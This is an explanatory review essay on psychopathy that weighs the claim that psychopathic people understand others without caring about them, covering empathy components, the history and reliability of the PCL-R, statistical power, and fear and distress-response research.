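# Psychopathy and the Claim of Social Understanding Without Moral Motivation

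## What it means to understand others without caring about them

Psychopathy is a pattern of personality traits that includes callousness, manipulation, shallow emotion and impulsive, irresponsible conduct. Clinicians and researchers usually assess it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), a 20-item scale scored out of 40, and in the United States they count a person as psychopathic at 30 or above. Chang, Tillem and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, estimate that about 1% of the general population and 15 to 25% of imprisoned adults reach that score. Far more people have some of the traits to some degree, and psychologists study these "psychopathic traits" in samples of ordinary people, often by questionnaire. Neither term means that a person is violent or criminal.

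The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book did much to shape the modern idea of psychopathy, described what Campos, Rocha and Barbosa (2023), in *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*, call the emotion paradox: highly psychopathic people grasp emotional information well enough but do not use it to guide what they do. In the strong form of the claim that later writers developed from this, psychopathic people understand others fully but do not care about them. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* explains that the theory is attractive because it accounts for both their ability to charm and manipulate people, which requires a grasp of what others think and feel, and their ability to harm people without remorse, which is easier for someone who feels nothing on their behalf. A related claim is that psychopathic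 people can tell you that an act is wrong, but this knowledge gives them no reason to refrain.

### The parts of empathy in one swindle

The word "empathy" is too broad to be useful here, though most people would sum all this up by saying that psychopaths lack it. Cuff and colleagues counted 43 distinct definitions in their review of the research, a figure that *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* repeats before discussing the inconsistent findings in psychopathy. A single case helps to separate the word's different meanings.

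Suppose a swindler on a dating site chooses a widow who has written that her evenings are long. He tells her he is an engineer working abroad. After six weeks of daily messages, he asks her to pay for an operation.

A man swindling a widow has to give her a false belief and maintain it, so he must keep track of what she believes as well as what he knows to be true. Psychologists call this ability cognitive theory of mind. Their classic test of it is the false-belief task, in which someone moves Sally's ball while she is away and the participant has to say where Sally will look for it. If the widow's daughter grows suspicious, the swindler also has to judge what the widow thinks the daughter thinks, which is harder and which researchers call a second-order judgement.

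He also has to work out that she is lonely, that the messages flatter her, and that she would be ashamed to tell her daughter about the money. Knowing what someone else feels is called affective theory of mind. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, warn against confusing it with the similarly named affective empathy, which would mean feeling some of her loneliness himself.

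Recognising expressions is a narrower skill than inferring states of mind. A swindler on a video call might see doubt on his victim's face and change the subject, but one who works only by letter doesn't need this skill. Song and colleagues exclude tests of basic facial expressions from their review because they consider reading a face and inferring a state of mind to be different processes. The two can still be hard to separate. In the widely used Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, participants see a photograph of a pair of eyes and choose the word that fits. Researchers have long counted it as a test of theory of mind, but some now think it measures only emotion recognition.

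The swindler does not need to share his victim's feelings. He may well have feelings about her, such as delight when the transfer arrives, but a feeling set off by someone else's situation is affective empathy only if it suits that person's state. *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)* illustrates a mismatch with the example of a person who reacts very happily to a friend who has lost all his money. Stietz, Jauk and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking*, use the word "empathy" only for sharing feelings and classify the understanding of others separately. Researchers who define the word differently can therefore agree on every fact about psychopathic people and still disagree about whether they "lack empathy".

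Concern, by contrast, means feeling sympathy for the widow and wanting things to go well for her. A nurse can be concerned for a patient without sharing the pain, and a person who shares another's distress too keenly may leave the room instead of helping. The swindler either has no concern for the widow or has too little to stop him.

Judging an act wrong is separate from being moved by that judgement. A man who cheats widows may judge that it is wrong and say so if asked. Covering his tracks is weak evidence that he judges it wrong, because it requires only that he expect other people to punish him. If he does judge it wrong, he may or may not feel even a slight pull against going on. *Rational, emotional, or both?* interprets studies that ask separately for a moral judgement and for a choice of action as evidence that psychopathic people might recognise a moral matter without acting on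 it.

So the fraud requires him to infer beliefs and feelings, and he can carry it out with no shared feeling, concern or moral motivation. But it doesn't prove that he lacks them, because a man with ordinary feelings and large debts could run the same fraud, hate himself for it and still send the last message. The story shows that a person could understand others without caring about them. Tests are needed to find out whether this is true of psychopathic people.

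### Weaker forms of the claim

The strong form has several weaker relatives, which researchers do not always keep apart from it.

On one view, psychopathic people understand others somewhat less well than average, and the shortfall in caring is larger. Recent pooled analyses of questionnaires suggest roughly this. Such people can still be successful manipulators, because an easy victim takes less understanding to deceive. The swindler, for example, chose a woman who had written publicly about her loneliness. We also don't hear about the women who found his messages odd and stopped replying. Famous confidence tricks are therefore poor evidence of exceptional insight, or even of normal insight.

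A second weaker form replaces "cannot" with "does not, unless there is a reason to". Keysers and Gazzola (2014) drew this distinction in *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy*, after brain-imaging work on vicarious activation, which is activity in a person's own pain or action regions while he watches someone else. Psychopathic people showed less of it when they merely witnessed pain, but the reduction was smaller when the experimenters asked them to empathise. Chang and colleagues similarly conclude that psychopathic people can largely take another's perspective on instruction but tend not to do it unprompted. In their view, conning someone requires deliberate attention to the victim's mind, while everyday life depends more on noticing things without being asked. A swindler who studies a widow closely for six weeks may not notice over dinner that his own brother is upset.

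This version changes both halves of the strong claim. Understanding is no longer fully intact, because a habit of not attending to other people is a real impairment in anyone who has to live among them. And if an instruction can increase the sharing of feelings, that sharing is not simply absent either. This second point calls for caution, since activity in a pain region on request is very different from wishing someone well. The evidence about what happens without prompting is also thin, and Chang and colleagues refer to a handful of studies.

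Alternatively, the strong form may fit only some psychopathic traits. Campos and colleagues gave questionnaires to 515 adults in the community. Boldness, which covers social dominance and calm under stress, was associated with better cognitive empathy and lower affective empathy, which is close to the classic picture. Meanness was associated with less of both, and disinhibition, meaning poor impulse control, only with less cognitive empathy. Participants described themselves, and bold people may well overrate their insight. But if the pattern is real, a single total score mixes people for whom the claim is nearly true with people for whom it is false.

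Some researchers even doubt that people with psychopathy care less about others. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen of the University of Toronto and three colleagues reviewed 66 studies of people assessed with the PCL scales. They found little evidence that these people's capacity for empathy differs from anyone else's, according to *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, Palo Alto University's digest of their 2025 article.

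### What it takes to show a dissociation

To choose between these versions, researchers look for a dissociation, which is evidence that one ability can be impaired while another stays intact. The idea comes from the study of brain damage. Psychopathy research focuses heavily on two brain regions. The amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe on each side of the head, plays a part in learning about threats and responding to other people's fear. Researchers think the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, helps work out how much each option in a decision is worth.

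*Autistic traits and positive psychotic experiences modulate the association of psychopathic tendencies* draws on lesion studies in which patients with vmPFC damage did badly on tasks that required them to understand another person's emotional state, but could still understand what others think and believe. Inferring feelings and inferring thoughts must therefore differ somewhere in the brain.

Evidence that psychopathic people understand others without caring about them is convincing only if the tests of understanding and caring are both sound and the same people take both. Suppose one team finds that prisoners in Germany pass a false-belief task and another finds that prisoners in Ohio barely react to pictures of suffering. Together, these results wouldn't show understanding without caring, because the two groups may differ in intelligence, age, drug use or how psychopathy was defined.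 Testing the same people removes that problem, but the tests may still be flawed. The false-belief task is suited to young children, and if nearly every adult passes it, psychopathic adults will too, even if they have a subtle weakness. Chang and colleagues suspect that a similar problem is behind the conflicting results on inferring feelings. Psychopathic participants tend to do well with simple cartoons and less well with a fifteen-minute film or second-order questions.

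People with psychopathy might do worse on tests of caring than on tests of understanding only because the caring tests are harder. A group with the reverse pattern would answer this objection, and psychologists often cite autistic people as an example, describing them as having reduced cognitive empathy but intact affective empathy. That contrast may be too neat, given how inconsistent the findings on psychopathy are.

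Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, come closer than most to the right design. They measured understanding and concern in the same 804 prisoners, using two scales from one questionnaire, each running from 0 to 28. They compared 178 men who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R with 289 who scored 20 or less. The high scorers reported less of both, and the gap was larger for concern. The gap in concern remained when the researchers held understanding constant, but the gap in understanding was no longer statistically significant when they held concern constant.

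That result favours the version in which caring is lower than understanding, but it counts against the strong form because understanding was lower too. However, the scale for understanding asks about the "tendency to spontaneously adopt the psychological point of view of others", so it measures a self-reported habit rather than an ability. The swindler who can read a widow but ignores his brother should score low if he answers honestly, even if his ability is perfect. Researchers also cannot count on honest or accurate answers. Chang and colleagues report that young people with callous traits describe their own understanding of others as nearly normal, while their parents and teachers rate it clearly lower. Radecki and colleagues concede that a performance test might have added something.

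### Effect size, power and null results

The first half of the strong form is that psychopathic people and others understand people equally well. Claims of no difference are unusually hard to support, and an invented example shows why.

Suppose that people without psychopathy score an average of 20 points on a test of understanding, with a standard deviation (the usual spread around the average) of 4, and that psychopathic people average 19. The effect size, which measures how large a difference is rather than how confident we are that it exists, is 1 divided by 4, or d = 0.25, which is small. If you picked one person from each group at random, the psychopathic one would have the higher score about 43% of the time. This effect size corresponds to a correlation of roughly −0.12. Song and colleagues found nearly the same correlation, −0.126, when they pooled 42 studies that used theory-of-mind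 tests.

Suppose a researcher tests 25 psychopathic people and 25 others, the group sizes in the earliest study that Song and colleagues include, from 1996. With so few people, chance alone will often push the two averages apart by a point or more. To be statistically significant, even on a lenient test that looks only for a deficit, the gap in the sample has to be at least about 1.9 points, but the true gap is 1. Only about 22% of such studies would detect it, a percentage known as the study's statistical power. The other 78% would produce a null result, meaning no statistically significant difference, and some researchers would wrongly conclude from it that understanding is intact in psychopathy.

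The 22% of studies that reach significance would also mislead, because to do so they must have found a gap nearly twice as large as the real one. A field made up of small studies will therefore report a mixture of "no deficit" and "marked deficit" when the true deficit is slight throughout. The actual research is uncomfortably close to this. Song and colleagues put the median power of the studies they pooled at about 21.8%, and calculate that a study needs around 388 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an association this small.

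Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, tested whether people with vmPFC damage, who do badly on tests of empathy, also avoid empathizing when they have the choice. On each of 40 trials, participants picked a card deck that told them either to consider another person's reaction to a picture or to attend to their own. The patients chose the other person's reaction on 33% of trials and healthy volunteers on 31%, a difference that was not significant. But only 12 patients had complete data on this task. Based on the spreads reported in the paper, the patients' true rate could lie anywhere from roughly 15 percentage points below the volunteers' to 19 above, so the study is too imprecise to rule out differences that would matter.

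The same caution applies to the review by Larsen and his colleagues. Of the 1,672 results they collected, 89% were null, but underpowered studies of a small, real deficit would also produce many nulls. In their breakdown, however, studies with more power had a higher share of null results (89.29%) than studies with less power (81.45%), which makes that explanation harder to accept. They take this as a hint that some of the positive findings are false positives.

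## From moral insanity to a scored checklist, 1801 to the present

Researchers must decide who counts as psychopathic before they can study psychopathy, and doctors and psychologists have decided this in very different ways over the past two centuries. The oldest descriptions were of people who could reason well but behaved appallingly. At first nobody credited them with a special grasp of other people's feelings, and the psychiatrist who did most to shape the modern idea thought they understood those feelings very little.

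### Sound reason and bad conduct

In 1801 the French physician Philippe Pinel described what he called *manie sans délire*, or mania without delirium. Most physicians of his day thought of madness as a failure of reason, but some of Pinel's patients were lucid and still became violent. One was a spoiled young landowner who threw a woman down a well because she had insulted him. Larsen, speaking on the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, traces the idea back further, to the American physician Benjamin Rush, who wrote in 1786 about people who had lost the ability to tell right from wrong. The two ideas differ, because Pinel's patients seemed to know right from wrong but could not control themselves.

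In 1835 the English physician James Cowles Prichard broadened Pinel's idea and renamed it moral insanity. "Moral" then covered feelings, temper and character as well as ethics. Prichard wrote that such a patient could talk and reason about anything put to him, but could not conduct himself "with decency and propriety in the business of life". *Psychopathic Personality*, an encyclopedia article, quotes the passage as a definition that few modern ones surpass.

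Prichard's category covered a good deal else, and the word that replaced it became just as broad. The German psychiatrist Julius Koch introduced "psychopathic" in 1888 for conditions he believed to be largely inherited. Emil Kraepelin, who did much to create the modern classification of mental illness, included a group of "swindlers", charming and persuasive people without loyalty who specialised in fraud and ran up debts. But he also counted quarrelsome people and compulsive addicts as psychopathic, and in 1934 Kurt Schneider added weak-willed people and hypochondriacs, by which time the word was almost useless for describing a patient.

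### Cleckley's colour-blind patients

Hervey Cleckley wanted to narrow the meaning of "psychopath". He worked at a state hospital in Georgia, where about an eighth of his patients fitted no existing diagnosis, according to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the “Psychopath”*. They conversed pleasantly and passed mental examinations, but their records showed that they could not lead normal lives. *The Mask of Sanity* (Cleckley, 1941) tells the stories of 15 such people and draws 16 criteria from them. Some criteria were signs of good mental health, such as charm, intelligence and an absence of nervousness. Others described wayward behaviour or signs of shallow feeling, such as a lack of remorse and an inability to love.

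Most of Cleckley's patients were not violent. They stole and forged for tiny sums at a high risk of getting caught, and he was struck by how pointless the crimes were. He also described a businessman, a physician and a psychiatrist who had the same inner disturbance in a milder form and kept their careers.

Cleckley thought these people felt every emotion faintly, and that this deprived them of a kind of knowledge. Larsen (2020), in *Psychopathy as moral blindness*, quotes the passage in which Cleckley compares the psychopath to a colour-blind man. Goodness, love and horror mean nothing to the psychopath, who is "lacking in the ability to see that others are moved". He can repeat the right words and say he understands, but he has no way of finding out that he doesn't. Cleckley believed his patients' abilities were excellent "at the only levels where we can formally test them" but disabled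 at a deeper one. He therefore borrowed the term "semantic" from the neurologist Henry Head, who had used it for a subtle loss of language after brain damage.

Cleckley's patient reasons soundly about facts and talks fluently about feelings, but he doesn't really know what he is talking about. The emotion paradox that Campos and colleagues ascribe to Cleckley covers only the patient's fluency about feelings. Cleckley's view differs from the later claim that psychopathic people understand others without caring about them. If a psychopathic man passes a written test about other people's emotions, supporters of the later claim will conclude that his understanding is intact, whereas Cleckley could reply that the man has only learned the words. That reply is hard to refute because Cleckley could count a pass as mimicry and a failure as evidence of the deficit.

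The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare gave the comparison a practical example in 1993. A colour-blind driver learns that the stop signal is the top light, so when he says he stopped at the red light, he means the top one. He still stops at the right moment, so he knows enough to drive. Likewise, a swindler who has learned from experience which messages comfort a lonely widow knows enough to defraud her. Whether to call that understanding depends on whether understanding a feeling requires having had one like it, and no test of the swindler's predictions could settle that.

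### Hare's checklist

Cleckley's idea at first persuaded few colleagues, and in a late edition of his book he called himself a voice crying in the wilderness. Criminologists such as William and Joan McCord, who studied prisoners, described someone colder and more aggressive than Cleckley's aimless charmers. The first two editions of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American psychiatric handbook, followed Cleckley. In 1980 its editors replaced his conception with antisocial personality disorder, which relies on observable behaviour such as fighting, lying and repeated law-breaking, because clinicians could agree on behaviour more easily than on character. Psychopathy has no entry in the handbook, and *Bold, Mean, Disinhibited* (Cockerill, 2026) points out that no psychiatrist will give it as an official diagnosis.

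Courts and prisons use it anyway, largely because of Hare. He published a first checklist in 1980 and the revised version, the PCL-R, in 1991. The rater interviews the person and also reads his file, which may include police, school and employment records, because a manipulative man may lie in an interview. Cleckley had similarly written that a doctor must follow these patients out of the ward and into the saloon. The rater scores each of the 20 items 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies in part and 2 if it clearly applies. Eighteen items fall into four groups, called facets, and the other two count only towards the total.

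One hypothetical prisoner ran a bogus investment firm until he was fifty and had hardly any earlier trouble with the police. Another has been in and out of custody since he was fourteen. He fights, loses every job and lies badly, and he has sometimes been sorry afterwards.

| Facet | Items | Maximum | Investment fraudster | Repeat offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Glib charm; inflated self-worth; habitual lying; conning | 8 | 8 | 2 |
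| Affective | Lack of remorse; shallow emotion; callousness and lack of empathy; refusal of responsibility | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Lifestyle | Craving for excitement; living off others; no realistic goals; impulsivity; irresponsibility | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Antisocial | Poor control of temper; early behaviour problems; juvenile crime; breach of release conditions; variety of crimes | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| No facet | Promiscuity; many short marital relationships | 4 | 4 | 4 |
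| Total | | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Both men count as psychopathic, so a researcher who compares "psychopaths" with other prisoners will average their results. Yet only the fraudster looks like a man who reads people well and cares nothing for them. The affective facet is worth only 8 points, so a person could score nothing for lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness and refusal of responsibility, and still reach 32. That must be very rare, because the facets tend to rise and fall together, but less extreme cases need not be.

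One PCL-R item rates callousness and lack of empathy, so a finding that high scorers show less concern for others partly repeats what the rater already recorded. No item rates how well the person understands other people, although successful conning implies some skill at it. Researchers using the PCL-R can therefore test the claim about understanding more independently than the claim about caring.

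The cut-off of 30 is a convention. Most statistical studies have found no natural break in the scores that would mark psychopathic people as a distinct kind. Researchers in Britain and elsewhere in Europe often use 25 instead. In 1999, David Cooke and Christine Michie compared prisoners in Scotland and North America and concluded that a score of 25 in Scotland reflected about the same level of the underlying traits as a 30 in North America. The checklist also has a shorter version for screening and a version for adolescents. Aftermath's *A Primer On Psychopathy* (2011) reports that raters need extensive training for these too, and that the manual for the youth version warns against ever labelling a child or adolescent a psychopath.

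### How far raters agree

Two clinicians can read the same file and disagree about whether a man's charm is glib. Researchers measure their agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give everyone identical scores and close to 0 when one rater's scores don't help predict the other's. Trained raters in research studies usually reach more than 0.8 on the total score. Even then, the typical error in a single score is about 3 points, so a man who scores 30 might easily have got 27 or 33 from someone else. An American court would count him as a psychopath at 33 but not at 27.

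Agreement drops sharply when raters work for opposing sides. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2008) found 23 cases in Texas in which two opposing experts had scored the same man for a hearing on whether to confine him as a sexual predator. The intraclass correlation was 0.39, and the differences usually favored the side that had hired each expert. The experts' scoring may have been biased, or lawyers may have chosen experts who habitually score high or low.

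In 2013 the same group ran an experiment in which lawyers did not choose the experts. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 of a standard deviation, a large effect. Items such as shallow emotion and lack of remorse leave plenty of room for this bias, because a rater can look up a juvenile record but has to judge whether an apology was sincere.

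The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?* reports that these scores have influenced decisions about parole and the death penalty in the United States. Larsen cites expert estimates from the early 2000s of 50,000 to 80,000 assessments a year in North America. He thinks the number may have grown as much as tenfold since, though he admits that his figures are far from perfect.

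### What belongs in the concept

In 2001 Cooke and Michie proposed dropping the antisocial items, along with the two that belong to no facet. They kept 13 items in three groups, covering a deceitful manner, deficient emotion and an irresponsible way of life. They argued that crime may result from psychopathic traits, so it should not also count as a symptom. Hare and his colleagues replied that persistent antisocial behaviour is part of the condition. Cooke and Michie's position is the better one for studying understanding and caring. A person with no points on the antisocial facet can reach the cutoff of 30 only by scoring the maximum on every other item, unless the rater omits items for lack of information and adjusts the total. Cleckley's businessman would almost certainly have fallen short, and people like him might be the best at understanding others.

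Christopher Patrick, Don Fowles and Robert Krueger tried to reconcile the competing conceptions in 2009 with the triarchic model, which breaks psychopathy into boldness, meanness and disinhibition. In Noba's teaching text *Psychopathy*, Patrick explains that Cleckley emphasised boldness and disinhibition, while the PCL-R leans towards meanness and disinhibition. Raters in Crego and Widiger's *Cleckley's psychopaths* (2016) did judge Cleckley's 15 original cases to be very bold. Under the triarchic model, a disinhibited person counts as psychopathic if he is also bold, mean or both.

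The model therefore predicts that how well psychopaths seem to understand others will depend on the instrument used to identify them. Campos and colleagues' questionnaire results, in which self-rated understanding rose with boldness and fell with meanness, fit that prediction. If the pattern holds for tested ability, prisoners selected with the PCL-R should do worse on tests of understanding than Cleckley's patients would have. Under the model, people who are bold and disinhibited but not mean can also count as psychopathic, and they need not lack concern for others.

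Work on children has concentrated on callous-unemotional traits, meaning lack of guilt, lack of empathy, shallow emotion and indifference to school performance. Parents or teachers often rate children aged 6 to 13 on a common 20-item measure, the Antisocial Process Screening Device. Children who are impulsive and badly behaved but not callous tend to react strongly to stress and lash out in anger. Those who are also callous are less anxious, learn less readily from punishment and plan more of their aggression. In 2013 the editors of the DSM's fifth edition recognized this distinction by adding the specifier "with limited prosocial emotions" to the diagnosis of conduct disorder. It applies to children who have shown at least two of the four traits for a year or more, in more than one setting.

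The American psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman drew a similar division among adults in the 1940s. He estimated, from his own clinical impressions, that about 85% of the people whom doctors called psychopaths were neurotics, whose misconduct came from inner conflict, and he reserved the term "primary" psychopathy for the remaining 15%. Later researchers kept the distinction and usually drew it by anxiety, which is low in the primary group and high in the secondary one. A person with secondary psychopathy may behave much like the repeat offender in the table and still feel guilty about it, so a study that does not separate the groups can find a modest average deficit in caring even though few of its participants have a deficit of that size.

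### How common it is

The estimate that about 1% of the general population is psychopathic depends on the PCL-R and its relatives. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled 15 studies of adults outside prison and found a prevalence of 4.5% across all instruments, but 1.2% in the studies that used the PCL-R. Many of the other studies used questionnaires, each with its own cut-off. Men scored as psychopathic more often than women, and people recruited through workplaces more often than students or community volunteers.

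Prisoners' scores also vary by region. The PCL-R manual gives an average score of 22.1 for North American prisoners, with 20.5% of them at 30 or above, while prisoners elsewhere average about 17.5. If scores outside North America follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8, about 7% of those prisoners would reach 30 and about 19% would reach 25, which is close to the North American share at 30. The lower cut-off of 25 is fair if European raters are stricter, as Cooke and Michie's comparison suggests, but it labels too many prisoners psychopaths if European prisons simply hold fewer of them.

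### Whether the diagnosis picks out anything real

Larsen argued in 2020 that a condition can be real without having a sharp boundary. He noted that no scientifically discoverable threshold separates blind people from sighted ones, and defended the view of psychopathy as a kind of moral blindness that comes in degrees. By 2025 he had turned against the diagnosis. His *Psychopathy Unmasked* examines research from 1980 to 2024 on five claims about psychopathic people: that they are extraordinarily dangerous, that treatment cannot help them, that they have a moral or emotional deficit, that their brains are abnormal, and that science has a good explanation of the condition. He concludes that the research supports none of the five and that courts should stop using psychopathy assessments.

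On the question of danger, he asks listeners of Big Brains to picture two groups of released prisoners, one with high PCL-R scores and one without. Five years later, everyone who has committed another crime puts on a red shirt. He says nobody could tell the groups apart by eye, although a careful count would show a small difference.

Larsen's essay for Aeon, *Psychopathy is a zombie idea. Why does it cling on?*, came out in February 2026. A zombie idea is one that researchers keep reviving after the evidence has refuted it. Larsen considers the defence that the traits exist but are too hard to measure, and answers that methods have improved greatly over two decades while the results have stayed null. Writers on psychopathy have also always described the traits as extreme, and extreme traits should be easy to detect. That is a good argument against the view that psychopathic people have no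 empathy at all, but a much weaker one against the view that they have somewhat less than average, since small studies easily miss a small difference.

In a book review, the philosopher Hane Htut Maung (2026) calls Larsen's position probably the most radical in the recent philosophical literature, since other critics object to how psychologists describe psychopathic people but accept that the category is useful. Jonathan Glover, for example, interviewed patients in a forensic hospital and found more varied moral outlooks than textbook accounts describe. Maung had earlier objected to the idea that psychopathy is a fixed biological type.

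The forensic psychologist Henry Richards told The Marshall Project that Larsen glosses over nuances and offers no convincing account of why a small number of people commit so many crimes. The second complaint is weaker than it sounds, because a diagnosis can be wrong even if no one has found the right one. In The Conversation's *Psychopathy* (2026), an academic attributes the inconsistent results to a mismatch between what researchers expect psychopathy to look like and how personality unfolds in real life, which would make the tests of empathy, moral reasoning and fear too narrow. That may be true, but it is a version of the defence that Larsen rejects, and supporting it would take broader tests that do find the traits.

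Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, accepts the diagnosis but told the podcast host Yascha Mounk, in an interview he reran in August 2026, that most people with psychopathy do not totally lack empathy or remorse. They feel them "very mildly or very rarely", perhaps only towards one or two people. She describes empathy as following a bell curve with a long, thin tail at the low end, and says she has worked with a few people in that tail who report never having felt anything like empathy.

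Larsen replies to such reports that a person may seem or claim to lack empathy without truly lacking it, and that scientists have never documented a clear case of someone who fits the whole description. Group comparisons are a poor way to look for such a person because, if Marsh is right, people in the far tail are rare even among high scorers, and a man can score 30 on the PCL-R without being one of them. Repeated tests of a few people chosen for extreme scores on the affective facet would challenge her claim much more than another comparison of average prisoners above and below the cut-off.

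## Weak fear and weak responses to distress, 1957 to the present

Clinicians who rate a man's remorse or shallow emotion depend heavily on what he says and how he says it. From the 1950s, psychologists looked for reactions that are harder to fake, such as sweating and blinking, and they began with fear. Cleckley had described patients who were never nervous and kept repeating acts that had serious consequences for them. The American psychologist David Lykken suspected that weak fear caused both.

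### Learning to avoid a shock

The diagnosis of psychopathy was loose at the time, and Lykken (1957) wanted a group that fitted Cleckley's description more closely. He gave institution psychologists 14 criteria drawn from Cleckley and asked which of the inmates diagnosed as psychopathic matched them best. He compared the best matches with other diagnosed inmates and with a control group.

Lykken built a maze partly from pinball machine parts. According to the Society for Psychophysiological Research's *SPR Award, 1998*, the citation for an award he received, it had 20 steps with four choices at each. One choice moved the person on. The other three were mistakes, and one of them also gave an electric shock. Participants had to learn the route, and Lykken left them to discover that they could avoid the shocks. Someone who ignored the shocks would get one on about a third of his mistakes. Ordinary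 people gradually shifted their mistakes towards the harmless choices. The psychopathic group learned the route as quickly as the controls but were worse at avoiding the shocks, so a general slowness to learn couldn't explain the result. Psychologists call this kind of learning passive avoidance, because the person learns to hold back from an act that brings punishment.

In another test, Lykken sounded a buzzer before giving a shock. After a few pairings, most people start to sweat when they hear the buzzer, and electrodes on the hand can detect it because sweat makes skin conduct electricity better. The psychopathic group sweated less in anticipation of the shock.

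Lykken's explanation became known as the low-fear hypothesis. According to it, most people hold back from a tempting but risky act because the thought of it makes them anxious, while psychopathic people feel the temptation just as strongly but are less anxious. There is some evidence that this fearlessness appears early. *Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy* (Eisenbarth, Patrick and colleagues, 2026) cites a long-term study in which adults who scored high on a psychopathy questionnaire at 28 had been less fearful and less inhibited at the age of three.

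Weak fear would explain why the threat of prison does not stop a man from stealing, but it less clearly explains why he does not care about his victim. A bomb-disposal officer may be almost fearless and care a great deal about the people in the building. Conversely, someone who refrains from stealing only because he fears arrest would lose no moral motivation if he stopped being afraid. Lykken answered that children ordinarily acquire a conscience partly through anxiety about punishment, so a fearless child is harder to bring up. On this account, the lack of concern results from temperament and upbringing together, and a skilful parent might prevent it.

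In 1970, Frank Schmauk got a result that was hard to reconcile with the low-fear hypothesis. He ran a modified version of the maze with three kinds of punishment. Psychopathic men with low anxiety had weak skin responses before a choice that might bring a shock or make the experimenter say "wrong", but their responses were not weak before a choice that might lose them money. Evidently they could respond physically to the prospect of punishment, at least when they cared about what they might lose.

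### Waiting for a shock

Robert Hare studied the question in the 1960s, before he devised his checklist. He had prisoners watch the numbers 1 to 12 appear in order and told them that a shock would come at number 8. A typical person's skin conductance starts to rise early in the count and keeps rising as the 8 approaches. The psychopathic prisoners' skin conductance rose less, and mostly just before the shock.

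Hare proposed that psychopathic people's fear of a harm falls off unusually steeply the further away it is in time. They may be afraid of a shock one second away, but one ten seconds away hardly affects them. Outside the laboratory the delays are much longer. A man who defrauds a widow in March may face arrest in November, so fear of arrest would have to restrain him eight months in advance.

Later researchers found the same weak anticipation when adult offenders waited for a burst of loud noise, according to *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task*, and some found weaker skin responses to the unpleasant event itself. But when Hare and two colleagues had prisoners wait for a loud noise in 1978, the psychopathic men's heart rates rose more than other prisoners' did, even though their skin responses were weak. Hare took this as a sign that they were actively shutting the threat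 out. If so, they had noticed the threat, and their "low fear" was the result of a defence against it.

Nearly all of these men were in prison, which may have biased the results. Eisenbarth and colleagues describe a study in Los Angeles that recruited men with high PCL-R scores through employment agencies. Those with a criminal conviction had weak heart-rate responses to stress, as psychopathic prisoners do, but those who had never been convicted had stronger responses than the comparison group. Stronger responses may help psychopathic people avoid being caught, in which case weak bodily fear is partly characteristic of those who are caught.

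It is harder to establish what people feel during these tests. In another study that Eisenbarth and colleagues review, 138 men from employment agencies spent two minutes describing their worst faults aloud while researchers recorded their skin conductance and heart rate. Men with marked psychopathic traits gave reports about their bodies that matched the recordings poorly. In a follow-up with 114 students and community members, the mismatch was associated with impulsive self-centredness instead. In a study of 64 inmates, researchers found no connection between psychopathic traits and awareness of one's own body.

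### Blinking at a loud noise

A sudden loud noise makes people blink, and they blink harder if they are already frightened. In 1993, Christopher Patrick, Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang tested this effect in 54 imprisoned sexual offenders, who looked at pleasant, neutral and unpleasant slides while bursts of noise came through headphones at unpredictable moments. Men with low PCL-R scores blinked hardest during unpleasant slides and most weakly during pleasant ones, as college students do. Unpleasant slides did not strengthen the blinks of the psychopathic men.

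Skin conductance rises with any excitement, so it cannot distinguish a reaction to a mutilated body from a reaction to an erotic photograph. The startle blink can, because it grows stronger during the first and weaker during the second. The psychopathic men rated the slides the same way as the other prisoners did, calling the unpleasant ones unpleasant, but those slides did not strengthen their blinks. This is close to what Cleckley described, though he relied on clinical impressions rather than measurements.

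The missing reaction was associated with the emotional features of psychopathy, not with a record of antisocial behaviour. Researchers often combine the interpersonal and affective facets of the PCL-R into Factor 1, and the lifestyle and antisocial facets into Factor 2. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy*, which pools studies of male offenders, reports a similar division for bodily responses to threat. Across nine studies and 801 men, the correlation with Factor 2 was −0.005, with plausible values from −0.10 to 0.09. So a habitual offender who scores high on Factor 2 alone probably reacts to threats like anyone else.

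### Other people's distress

In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair proposed a theory about responses to other people's suffering rather than one's own. He drew on research on animal behaviour, which had found that when a dog losing a fight bares its throat, the winner usually breaks off the attack. Blair thought humans have something similar, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism.

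Suppose a four-year-old boy grabs a toy from his sister and she bursts into tears. Her crying triggers a withdrawal response in which he stops and looks at her, and his heart beats faster. He doesn't have to work out what she is feeling. After several such quarrels, grabbing a toy begins to trigger the response, much as the buzzer came to trigger sweating in Lykken's experiment. Now the mere thought of grabbing the toy makes him uncomfortable, and he comes to regard grabbing as bad even if no adult has ever scolded him for it. When he is older, he can imagine the distress of someone he has never met, and this triggers the same response.

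A boy in whom the mechanism is weak can still learn that grabbing makes his sister cry. He may even use this knowledge to get his own way, but it doesn't make him reluctant to grab. Unlike Lykken's theory, Blair's directly explains how someone could understand distress and be unmoved by it. It explains less about kindness. A boy who dislikes the sound of crying can cover his ears, so an aversion to distress falls short of concern for the distressed person.

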